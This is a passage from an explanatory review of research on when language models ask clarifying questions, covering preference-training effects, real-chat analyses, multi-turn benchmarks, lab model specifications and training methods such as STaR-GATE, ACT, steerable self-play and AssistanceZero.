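People don't ask many clarifying questions either, so it matters a great deal whether a model asks them at the right moments. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement between two raters, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect agreement. Two human professionals who each wrote the next message scored 48 for clarifying questions, based on only four cases, while GPT-3.5 scored about zero.

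To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues tested versions of Llama 7B on the emotional support conversations. These included versions trained with DPO and PPO, two preference-training algorithms, and both had learned from real people's ratings.

| | Clarifying questions | Agreement with people | Follow-up questions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.1% | 48 | 27.9% | 36 |
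| Pretrained only | 3.0% | 14 | 15.6% | 18 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.2% | 14 | 15.2% | 19 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 2.1% | 5 | 11.2% | 12 |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 2.6% | 7 | 12.1% | 13 |

Clarifying questions were hardly less common in the last two rows, and with PPO they became slightly more common. The single-turn argument is therefore not a full explanation, because it implies that they should have dropped sharply there. The largest drop came earlier, when the model learned to imitate example replies. Preference training did reduce follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter, and it more than halved the model's agreement with people on when to clarify.

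A second experiment followed another model, Mistral 7B, through its training. Agreement with people showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning and then fell during DPO, for all three kinds of act. Meanwhile, the share of clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. These acts are so rare that the figures for any one version of the model are very uncertain, but in both experiments preference training made the timing of questions worse. The experiments don't show that it made clarifying questions rarer.

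Replies with questions were only slightly less likely to be preferred. In UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the Mistral experiment, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Assuming no pair had a question in both replies, a reply with a question won about 43% of the time, far more often than the 20% in the example above. A language model supplied these ratings, and the count includes questions of every kind, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would rate a good clarifying question.

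Shaikh and colleagues suspect that assistants ask few questions because of how developers collect ratings. Non-expert raters can agree that a reply should be accurate, relevant and clear, and they see only one step of the conversation, so their ratings favor replies that are immediately relevant to the prompt. A therapist or a teacher might judge the same replies differently.

### What happens in real chats

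In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz, analysed real users' English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant for another.

| Share of turns | Chats with a model | Chats with a human assistant |
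|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant says more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

In the paper, models asked for clarification exactly as often as human assistants did. Its headline finding, that models are three times less likely to clarify than humans, comes from comparing the models with their users.

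Users corrected models six times as often as human assistants, which is better evidence that something is wrong. It suggests that the human assistants needed few questions because they rarely misunderstood. The tasks were different, though, and people probably bring vaguer requests to a chatbot than to a crowd worker with a script. Models also seem to give longer answers instead of asking questions, as Gemini did when it listed the actors from four versions of the Santa film.

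Misunderstandings tended to persist within a conversation. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 right after a turn that had signalled one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. The researchers describe this as failures compounding, but difficult requests would produce the same pattern even if one failure did not cause another.

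The team then built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time otherwise.

I would be wary of that 2%, a reader might say, after seeing some of the items.

In one benchmark prompt, the user asks for a prediction for a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The benchmark counts only a clarifying question as correct, although the model's real problem is that it lacks current information. In another, the user asks for a heading for a digital marketing agency. The benchmark requires a follow-up question, but many users would prefer a heading. This strict marking partly explains the low scores.

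### Answering too early and not recovering

Answering first works only if the assistant can use corrections well. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models are often bad at this. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, one maths problem begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later messages say how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many melt and how many he wants.

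They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. As a check, they also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, in case cutting up the instructions had lost information. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Query a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
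| Call software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describe a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solve a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarise documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, spreading the instruction over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. Most of this drop came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on an instruction scored only 16% lower, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later confuse with what the user had said.

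One variant shows that committing early hurts performance. At the end of each conversation, the user repeated every piece in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1 without the reminder and 90.9 when it received the same list at the start. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier turns, including the model's own wrong attempts.

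For the Santa question, answering first is worth 0.97 only if a correction always leads to the right answer. If the model recovers from a wrong first answer with probability s, answering first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (s − 0.1), which is less than the 0.90 for asking when s is below about 0.77. An assistant that handles corrections badly should therefore ask more questions, provided it handles the answers to them better.

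The experiment doesn't test whether models ask good questions, because the simulated user reveals the next piece whether or not the model asks for it. A model could therefore do well by waiting. The experiment also doesn't compare training stages, so it can't show whether preference training causes the early answers. The setting is artificial too, although Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations are probably harder, since real users don't always supply everything in the end.

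A follow-up, *Found in Conversation* (2026), used the same test on five small open models and concluded that training can largely close the gap. The answers used in that training came from each model's own single-turn behaviour, so the models must already have been able to solve the tasks. The size of the gap in the leading models of late 2026 is unclear. The 39% figure may not apply to them, because the strongest models in the original study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old.

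### Imitation, benchmarks and impatient users

The Llama results suggest that imitation is a cause, and the example replies that models learn from contain few questions. In UltraChat, the fine-tuning dataset for the Mistral experiment, the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of samples. The habit may start even earlier, in pretraining. The pretrained Llama asked follow-up questions about half as often as people did, and Shaikh and colleagues suggest that text written as instructions and answers, which is common in pretraining data, biases models towards just carrying out requests.

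Most benchmarks also discourage questions, because they give a model a complete instruction and score its first reply, so a question earns zero. A developer who uses such scores to choose between two versions of a model will favour the one that never asks, even if no rater was involved. The scores omit the same term as before, but here the omission affects which model the developer releases.

Real requests often aren't complete in this sense. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that in about half of the conversations it examined, some part of what the user wanted appeared only in messages before the last one. A test built from final messages alone would omit that part, so it couldn't measure whether the model had kept track of it.

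Users may prefer a quick answer that they can fix. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time in January 2026 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. That March, it described GPT-5.4 as needing "less back and forth". This evidence is indirect, since waiting for a model to think is different from answering its question, and a company has its own reasons to advertise speed. But GPT-5.4 also shows a plan before it finishes, and being able to redirect it while it works makes corrections easier, which is a good reason for it to ask less.

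### What the laboratories want their models to do

In their written rules, the companies don't tell models to avoid questions. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By October 2025, the rule had become close to a value-of-information test. OpenAI wants the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for the missing information in files or on the web before asking. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the assistant should usually attempt the task and say what would improve the result.

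The examples show how fine the distinctions are:

| Request | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless earlier conversations show which one the user follows |
| Translate Python code into JavaScript, with only code as output | Choose a runtime environment and note it in a comment |

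The Rochester and Giants examples seem to pose the same problem, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the assistant should guess in the first and ask in the second. A plausible reason is that most people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, whereas "the Giants" could easily mean a baseball or a football team. The Valentine's card example is the hardest case for single-turn ratings because the approved reply contains no card, and a rater would have to compare it with a reply that contains a finished one.

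OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and its summary of the changes doesn't mention clarifying questions.

In Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on interpretation. They want Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

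Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI calls its Model Spec partly a target and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach models to act against it (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that OpenAI models' overall compliance with the Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their test has 596 prompts for 225 separate points, which is too few to show how well a model follows any one rule.

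Their grader model scores a single reply, as in ordinary preference training, but it also has the Model Spec and a short note on what a good reply to that prompt must do. When the people who wrote the rules have anticipated a case and judged that a question is worth asking, as with the Valentine's card, the grader can reward that question without seeing the rest of the conversation.

### Needless questions

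Telling a model to ask more questions tends to produce them in the wrong places. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up where necessary, but not to overdo it, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, compared with 28% for people. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, but the model and people agreed on where to ask them slightly less often than expected by chance.

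Models can also learn to ask questions and make offers that serve no purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…". Such offers give the user more to read without helping the model understand what the user meant.

Even researchers who label when a model lacks information can mark a request as underspecified when the model has enough to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark of conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece, and each turn counts as underspecified until all the necessary pieces have appeared. When eight people checked the labels, they found that some of the "necessary" pieces only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. The researchers removed those pieces from the requirements and dropped other faulty items, which left 423 of the 504 conversations. With the original labels,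 a model would have lost marks for answering when it already had all the information it needed.

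## How can a model learn when to ask from simulated conversations?

At every turn, REVOIR recalculates the value of asking a question. Training can do much of this work in advance. Developers simulate many conversations, score how each one ends, and train the model on those that end well, so that it later asks or answers without explicit calculation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training an assistant to clarify cut its hidden reasoning by 1,551 tokens per round in tests with real people and lengthened the messages they saw by 131 tokens.

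These methods differ mainly in what they reward, which determines whether a model learns when to ask or only what to ask.

### Copying people who ask

*Assistance with large language models* was the first paper to apply the assistance framing explicitly to a large language model, but it trained the model only by imitation, with no reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues started from AmbigQA, a collection of vague questions that people had typed into Google, each with several clear rewrites. For 611 of the vague questions, human labellers wrote a clarifying question and then answered it once for each thing the user could have meant. This produced 1,771 four-turn dialogues, each with a vague question, a clarifying question, a clarification and an answer.

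They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these dialogues, on the 611 vague questions paired with their clarifying questions, and on 12,311 clear questions paired with direct answers. In testing, another copy of GPT-3 played the user. The table shows how often the final answer exactly matched a correct one.

| Model | Vague questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that cannot ask | 0.140 | 0.244 |
| Assistant, choosing for itself | 0.161 | 0.242 |
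| Assistant, forced to answer | 0.134 | 0.244 |
| Assistant, forced to ask | 0.166 | 0.205 |
| Assistant trained on rebalanced data | 0.131 | 0.167 |

The gain on vague questions was small, even though a clarified question contains almost as much information as a clear one. This was partly because the assistant failed to ask for clarification on 44.6% of the vague questions. Clarifying questions made up less than 5% of the first replies in its training data. Cutting the direct answers to 611, to match the number of clarifying questions, lowered the failure rate to 7.1%, but it also raised the rate of needless questions from 1.2% to 12.2% and reduced accuracy.

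The drop doesn't show that asking more is harmful, because the rebalanced model had only a twentieth as many direct answers to learn from, and forcing the original model to ask about every vague question slightly raised its accuracy. But how often a model trained by imitation asks depends on the mix of clarifying questions and direct answers in its training examples, and as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the right mix for real use.

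### Keeping the questions that lead to a better answer

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, score questions by what they achieve. Their method uses three models. The Questioner (Mistral 7B) sees only a task, such as advising someone on a job interview. The Roleplayer (Mixtral) plays a user with a detailed persona, and the Oracle (GPT-4) sees both the task and the persona and writes a reference answer. Training then repeats four steps:

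1. Simulate ten conversations for each pair of task and persona, with up to three questions in each.
2. Keep the conversation after which the original Questioner assigns the highest probability to the reference answer.
3. Have the current Questioner complete the task at the end of that conversation.
4. Fine-tune the original Questioner on the questions from step 2 and the answers from step 3.

Averaged over all the tasks and personas, the goal is to maximise:

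log P(reference answer | task, conversation)

In principle, this avoids the main weakness of information gain, because a question earns reward only if the reply makes a good answer more likely. In practice, that depends on what the Oracle puts in the reference answer. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who receives mysterious letters. GPT-4's interview advice for her includes preparing for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". The Questioner can therefore earn reward for finding out about the letters, although they have nothing to do with the interview.

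The researchers created 25,500 combinations of task and persona for training and testing. After two rounds, GPT-4 as judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When other models played the user, the best figures were 65% and 62%. Better questions explain only part of the improvement, because the trained model had also learned to make better use of the replies. When the original model wrote the answers from the trained model's conversations, those answers won at most 57% of comparisons, and only 50% after the third round.

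Step 3 was essential. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. A model trained on GPT-4's reference answers invented facts about the user, because those answers contained details that were missing from the conversations.

STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to ask, because it doesn't penalize questions and it sets the number of questions in each conversation at random.

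### Judging a reply by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the model either ask a clarifying question or answer. They try to account for the value of the rest of the conversation, which single-turn ratings omit. They take a question with several accepted answers and treat each answer as the one a different user wants.

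1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A user simulator replies to each clarifying question as each of the users, and the model gives each user a final answer.
3. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies immediately.
4. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
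5. The model learns from the resulting preferences through DPO.

In the Santa example, "Edmund Gwenn" scores 0.5 and a question that separates the two films scores 1. The answer would still score 0.5 if 99% of users meant the 1947 film, because every reading counts equally. The scoring penalizes a question only in a tie, so even a tiny improvement justifies asking.

They tested three small open models on AmbigQA and measured how well the final answers matched those the users wanted, out of 100.

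| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, then simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulated outcomes were clearly better than single-turn preferences for learning what to ask. Models that chose whether to ask did so on 56–61% of the questions. They lost most of the benefit and scored lower than models that always asked and had learned only by imitation.

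The results on clear questions suggest a flaw in the simulation. On questions with only one accepted answer, asking for clarification raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3, although there was nothing to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find answers in general. But their simulated user knew the answer, and although they discarded replies that stated it outright, the remaining replies could still contain hints. A real person who asks who played Santa can't give such hints because they don't know the answer.

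### Contrasting asking with answering

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which starts from human conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled "clarify" or "answer". For each turn, the human-written reply is the preferred example, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected one that does the opposite. If the human-written reply is a clarifying question, for instance, Gemini writes an answer.

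During training, the current model also writes its own reply to each turn. If it answers a turn labeled for clarification, or asks for clarification on a turn labeled for an answer, its reply becomes the new rejected example. If its choice matches the label, a simulated user continues the conversation. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if the final answer is correct and the rejected example if it isn't. DPO then updates the model.

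One of the tests, PACIFIC, consists of questions about companies' financial tables. In one case, the user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the table gives figures for 2018 and 2019. A model trained only by imitating 50 conversations answered with the 2019 figure. After training with ACT, the model asked which year the user meant and then gave the correct figure for 2018.

| Training on PACIFIC | Choosing to ask or answer, 50 conversations | Answers after asking, 50 | Choosing to ask or answer, 250 conversations | Answers after asking, 250 |
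|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 62.0 |
| ACT without simulated later turns | 81.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |

Macro F1 measures how well the model chooses between asking and answering. It gives the two equal weight even though few requests call for a question. ACT helped most when examples were scarce, and with 250 conversations imitation did nearly as well.

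The last row shows that simulating the rest of the conversation hardly affected the choice between asking and answering, which the model learned mainly from the labels. The simulation helped the model use the user's reply, as the kept conversations did in STaR-GATE. Chen and colleagues say their biggest limitation is that they treat these labels as objective. Their method can also run without human labels, but a classifier must then infer each action.

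### Putting a price on questions and words

A model trained by any of these methods has one fixed attitude to questions, although a driver who is listening to the assistant and an office worker at a large screen may want different things. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the user's costs in the prompt and train the model to maximise:

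reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy is the word overlap with the correct answer, scored from 0 to 100. The reward has the same form as the assistance game's R = G − C, with α and β as the penalties for a question and a word. The assistant can answer, give several answers for different interpretations of the request, or ask a question, which it may do only once.

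In one example from their prompts, a user asks when the first Harry Potter came out, which could mean the book or the film. Suppose a guess takes one word and is right half the time, listing both dates takes 15 words, and asking which one the user means guarantees a correct one-word answer.

| Price of a question (α) | Price of a word (β) | Guess | Give both dates | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 49.9 | **98.5** | 89.9 |
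| 2 | 5 | 45 | 25 | **93** |
| 60 | 5 | **45** | 25 | 35 |

The model learns through repeated rounds of self-play:

1. For each request, the system simulates 192 conversations with a user who knows the intended reading. The price of a question is 0, 2 or 20, and the price of a word is 0.1, 0.7 or 5.
2. It discards conversations with very inaccurate final answers, and those where the simulated user ignored what the assistant said.
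3. It groups the rest by price and by the sequence of actions. There are four sequences, since the assistant can give one answer or several, with or without asking first.
4. It averages the reward of each sequence within each reading, then across the readings, and picks the best sequence.
5. For every reading, it adds the highest-scoring conversation that follows this sequence to the training data. It then fine-tunes the assistant and starts again, for three rounds in all.

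Step 4 is meant to stop the model from learning to make lucky guesses. Suppose a question lowers the score by 20, a word lowers it by 5, and the user asks about Santa. If the user meant the 1947 film, guessing "Edmund Gwenn" scores 90 and asking first scores 70, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring conversation would learn to guess. But the same guess scores −10 if the user meant the remake. Averaged over both readings, guessing scores 40 and asking still scores 70.

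However, the published algorithm applies the filter in step 2 before it takes the average, which weakens this protection. A wrong name shares no words with the right one, so the filter discards that conversation. If the model sometimes guesses each actor, only the correct guesses remain for each reading, and guessing is worth 90 again. On AmbigQA, the accuracy filter removed 66% of the conversations in the first round.

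Berant and colleagues also ran one round without grouping the conversations by action. The average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was −11.5, compared with 2.0 with grouping, while on PACIFIC the difference was only about one point. On AmbigQA, the model trained without grouping was slightly more accurate, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its lower reward. But it lost about 30 points per conversation for questions and words, instead of 15. Grouping seems to have mainly taught the model to use fewer questions and words.

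The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B. These are the average rewards over all the combinations of prices:

| Policy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives one answer | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always asks, then gives one answer | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Always gives several answers | −46.5 | −25.4 | −21.4 | −4.0 |
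| Fine-tuned on direct answers | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
| Trained with prices | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best sequence, chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

Training with a penalty for asking helped much more on PACIFIC than on AmbigQA, where it beat fine-tuning on direct answers by only three points on ambiguous questions and had no measurable advantage on clear ones. This makes sense because clarifying questions helped little on AmbigQA. Forcing the untrained model to ask raised its accuracy on ambiguous questions from 14.3 to 16.3 on AmbigQA, but from 52.3 to 62.7 on PACIFIC. A two-point gain roughly offsets a penalty of 2 but is far smaller than a penalty of 20.

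The trained model asked a question in response to 43% of the ambiguous requests on PACIFIC and 21% of the clear ones. Some of the questions about clear requests may have been harmless, because a third of the conversations had no penalty for asking.

The trained model asked less when the penalty per question was higher and gave fewer multiple answers when the penalty per word was higher, even at penalties it had not seen in training. The untrained model mostly failed to adjust. The trained model's individual decisions were less reliable. When raising the penalty per question from 0 to 20 changed whether it was best to ask, the model made the right change 62% of the time on PACIFIC and 45% on AmbigQA. When the penalty per word rose from 0.1 to 5, it correctly switched between one answer and several only 14% of the time on PACIFIC and 9% on AmbigQA.

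Word overlap is also a generous measure of accuracy. In one of Berant and colleagues' examples of a good clarifying question, the user asks when Frontier took over Verizon in California. After asking for clarification, the model answers "April 1, 2017". The correct date is April 1, 2016, but the answer scores about 67 points because two of the three words match.

### Training a model to give several answers

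If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the assistant can give the totals for the men's and women's teams instead of asking which team they meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) describes training models to reply this way, listing the possible readings with an answer to each. The training uses reinforcement learning and rewards recall on ambiguous requests, meaning the share of valid answers that the reply includes. On clear requests it rewards precision, which falls if the model invents extra readings.

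The training data needs only a set of valid answers for each request, so nobody has to write clarifying questions or simulate a user. The models covered more valid answers than the alternatives in tests of conversational question answering and of translating requests into formal queries. But the model can't learn from recall alone when a list is too long for the user. Berant's penalty for each word adds that signal.

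### What each method optimises

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

information in the reply = log P(correct answer | conversation) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the reward can't drift as the model learns. The model also earns a bonus of 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous request without asking or asks about a clear one.

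Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked a clarifying question in testing, even though it had been trained to imitate conversations that contained them. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter version asked one in response to 87% of the ambiguous requests on PACIFIC and 26% of the clear ones. Because only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, about three in five of its questions were about requests that were already clear.

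Removing the bonus made the model ask about ambiguous requests much less often, and removing the information reward made its answers after a question less accurate. As with ACT, the labels mainly helped the model learn when to ask.

| Method | What training favours | What limits the number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Replies like those people wrote | The mix of examples |
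| STaR-GATE | Conversations that make the reference answer likelier | Nothing |
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Replies that satisfy the most readings | Ties go to the direct answer |
| ACT | The labelled action, then a correct final answer | The labels |
| Berant and colleagues | Accuracy minus the cost of questions and words | Prices in the prompt |
| CIGAsk | Accuracy, informative replies and the labelled action | A fixed penalty on clear requests |

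Berant's reward is the closest to the assistance game, because it lets the model leave an ambiguity unresolved when the drawbacks of asking would outweigh the benefits. A label that only marks whether a request is ambiguous doesn't show whether a question is worthwhile. CollabLLM also relies on outcomes instead of such labels, rewarding replies for their effect on the rest of a conversation.

### Ambiguity or the style of ambiguous questions?

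Models trained on labels might learn what ambiguous questions tend to look like without learning to recognise ambiguity. The data in *Assistance with large language models* makes this easy, because the clear questions are rewrites of the vague ones with details added. For example, "Who invented computers?" becomes "Who invented the concept of a digital computer?" A model could do fairly well by asking for clarification whenever a question is short.

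The results on AmbigSQL are more suspect. Chen and colleagues built this test themselves, and made its ambiguous database requests by systematically altering clear ones. After imitating 100 conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly between asking and answering 97.2% of the time, and after ACT with 250 conversations it did so 99.9% of the time. But its final queries returned the right result only 52.3% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with ten examples, wrote queries that returned the right result 63.5–70.3% of the time, but it chose correctly between asking and answering only 72–79% of the time. The small model is unlikely to understand ambiguity better than Gemini, so it probably learned to spot the alterations.

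On Abg-CoQA, a reading test, the models barely learned to distinguish questions that need clarification from those that don't. If 88% of the questions need no clarification, a model that never asks has an accuracy of 88.0% and a macro F1 of 46.8. Ordinary DPO with 250 conversations produced exactly these scores, while ACT reached an accuracy of 86.2% and a macro F1 of 53.3.

The model that learned from simulated outcomes didn't detect ambiguity well either. With Llama 2 as the base, its choices about when to ask agreed with human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random and 59.0% for a separate classifier trained to predict when a question was necessary. But the model's final answers scored slightly higher than when the classifier chose when to ask, at 24.3 compared with 23.9. Zhang, Knox and Choi argue that the model learned to ask when it could use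 the reply. That would be a more useful skill than detecting ambiguity, since asking which film the user means doesn't help if the model doesn't know who was in either one.

PACIFIC gives better evidence that models can learn more than style, because ambiguity there depends on the table and the conversation. "What was the net carrying amount of long-term debt?" looks complete but may be ambiguous because the table has figures for two years, while the previous question makes a fragment like "How about 2018?" clear. ACT therefore can't have reached its score of 89.6 for choosing when to ask by using only the wording of single questions. But a simple rule, such as asking whenever nobody has mentioned a year, might still do well on many of these requests.

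*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests a similar skill in a shopping task, where the assistant has to work out which object the user means. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered after the right number of questions in 89.1% of the episodes that needed two and 66.7% of those that needed three. ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, did so in only 64.7% and 34.2%, and it usually failed by answering one question too early. Recognising vague phrases wouldn't be enough to avoid this error, because the model also has to judge whether one more question is needed.

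Models may already represent ambiguity without using that information reliably. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (*Trick or Neat*, 2025) altered ambiguous sentences by replacing words with synonyms or changing the word order. Models couldn't reliably identify the ambiguity when prompted, but simple classifiers using their internal activations sometimes exceeded 90% accuracy. Irrelevant cues also affect prompted judgements. Su and Cardie found that retrieved documents made models more likely to call a question clear without helping them recognise the ambiguous ones.

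One way to test whether a model relies on style would be to reword a question while keeping it ambiguous. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a language model used for this tends to choose one reading and write only that one, so the ambiguity disappears. Retraining CIGAsk on each new dataset, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't test for a reliance on style, because the model can learn each dataset's style again. It would be simpler to keep the question and change the context. If someone deleted the 2018 column from the financial table, a model that had learned only the style of ambiguous questions would still ask which year the user meant.

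## Does training on whole conversations beat training on single-turn ratings?

A fair test would train the same model twice, on the same data and with the same judges, who would score single replies in one run and whole conversations in the other. Few researchers have done this. Most compare their assistant with one that learned by imitation, or with an ordinary chat model that got no further training. Beating the ordinary chat model shows that further training helped, but further single-turn training might have helped just as much.

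### Building houses in Minecraft

The Minecraft game designed by Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10^400 possible goals, while most earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The player sees a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see, and both place and break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. They share a reward, which rises by 1 when an action brings the grid closer to the blueprint and falls by 1 when an action takes it further away. They can watch each other but can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the player builds and breaks.

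The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to high reward. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, but it barely learned to help with hidden ones. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so placing a block has a negative expected reward when it is less than 50% likely to be right. Most of the assistant's guesses are wrong early in training, so it learns not to place blocks. The reward is also noisy, because it depends partly on the player's moves and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

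AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither what the player will do next nor what its own moves are worth, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both:

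1. A neural network reads everything the two have done so far. It predicts which block belongs at each position in the finished house and what the player will do next. It also suggests moves for the assistant and estimates the future reward.
2. A search simulates many sequences of moves, using the predictions to fill in the player's actions and the rewards. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some position, placing stone there counts as 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points.
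3. The assistant chooses its move from the results of the search.
4. Training then corrects the predictions using the real blueprint and the player's real moves, and teaches the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred.

The table shows how the algorithms did with a simulated player on houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
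|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best of many variants | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

After training, the network did just as well without the search, but a version without memory of earlier moves gave no help. PPO still did poorly when it was also trained to predict the house as a side task, so the benefit seems to come from planning with the predictions.

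For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built two baselines that imitate the usual training of language models. One learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other started from that model and learned to copy a human expert who had acted as the assistant in nine recorded games. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning. A different simulated player, chosen because it built at about the speed of real people, gave these results:

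| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Next-move prediction | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small, but the gap between 3.1 and 1.7 is well outside the margins of error.

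The experiment had no RLHF baseline. The researchers explain that RLHF usually compares single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movement. A rater could hardly tell whether a step left is better than a step up. They add that imitation alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF. These are fair reasons for leaving out the baseline, although raters could have compared longer stretches of play. But without it, the experiment can't show that an assistance game beats RLHF. In a summary for general readers, Laidlaw and colleagues say they developed the weaker assistant with techniques similar to ChatGPT's, which somewhat overstates the similarity because they skipped the preference training.

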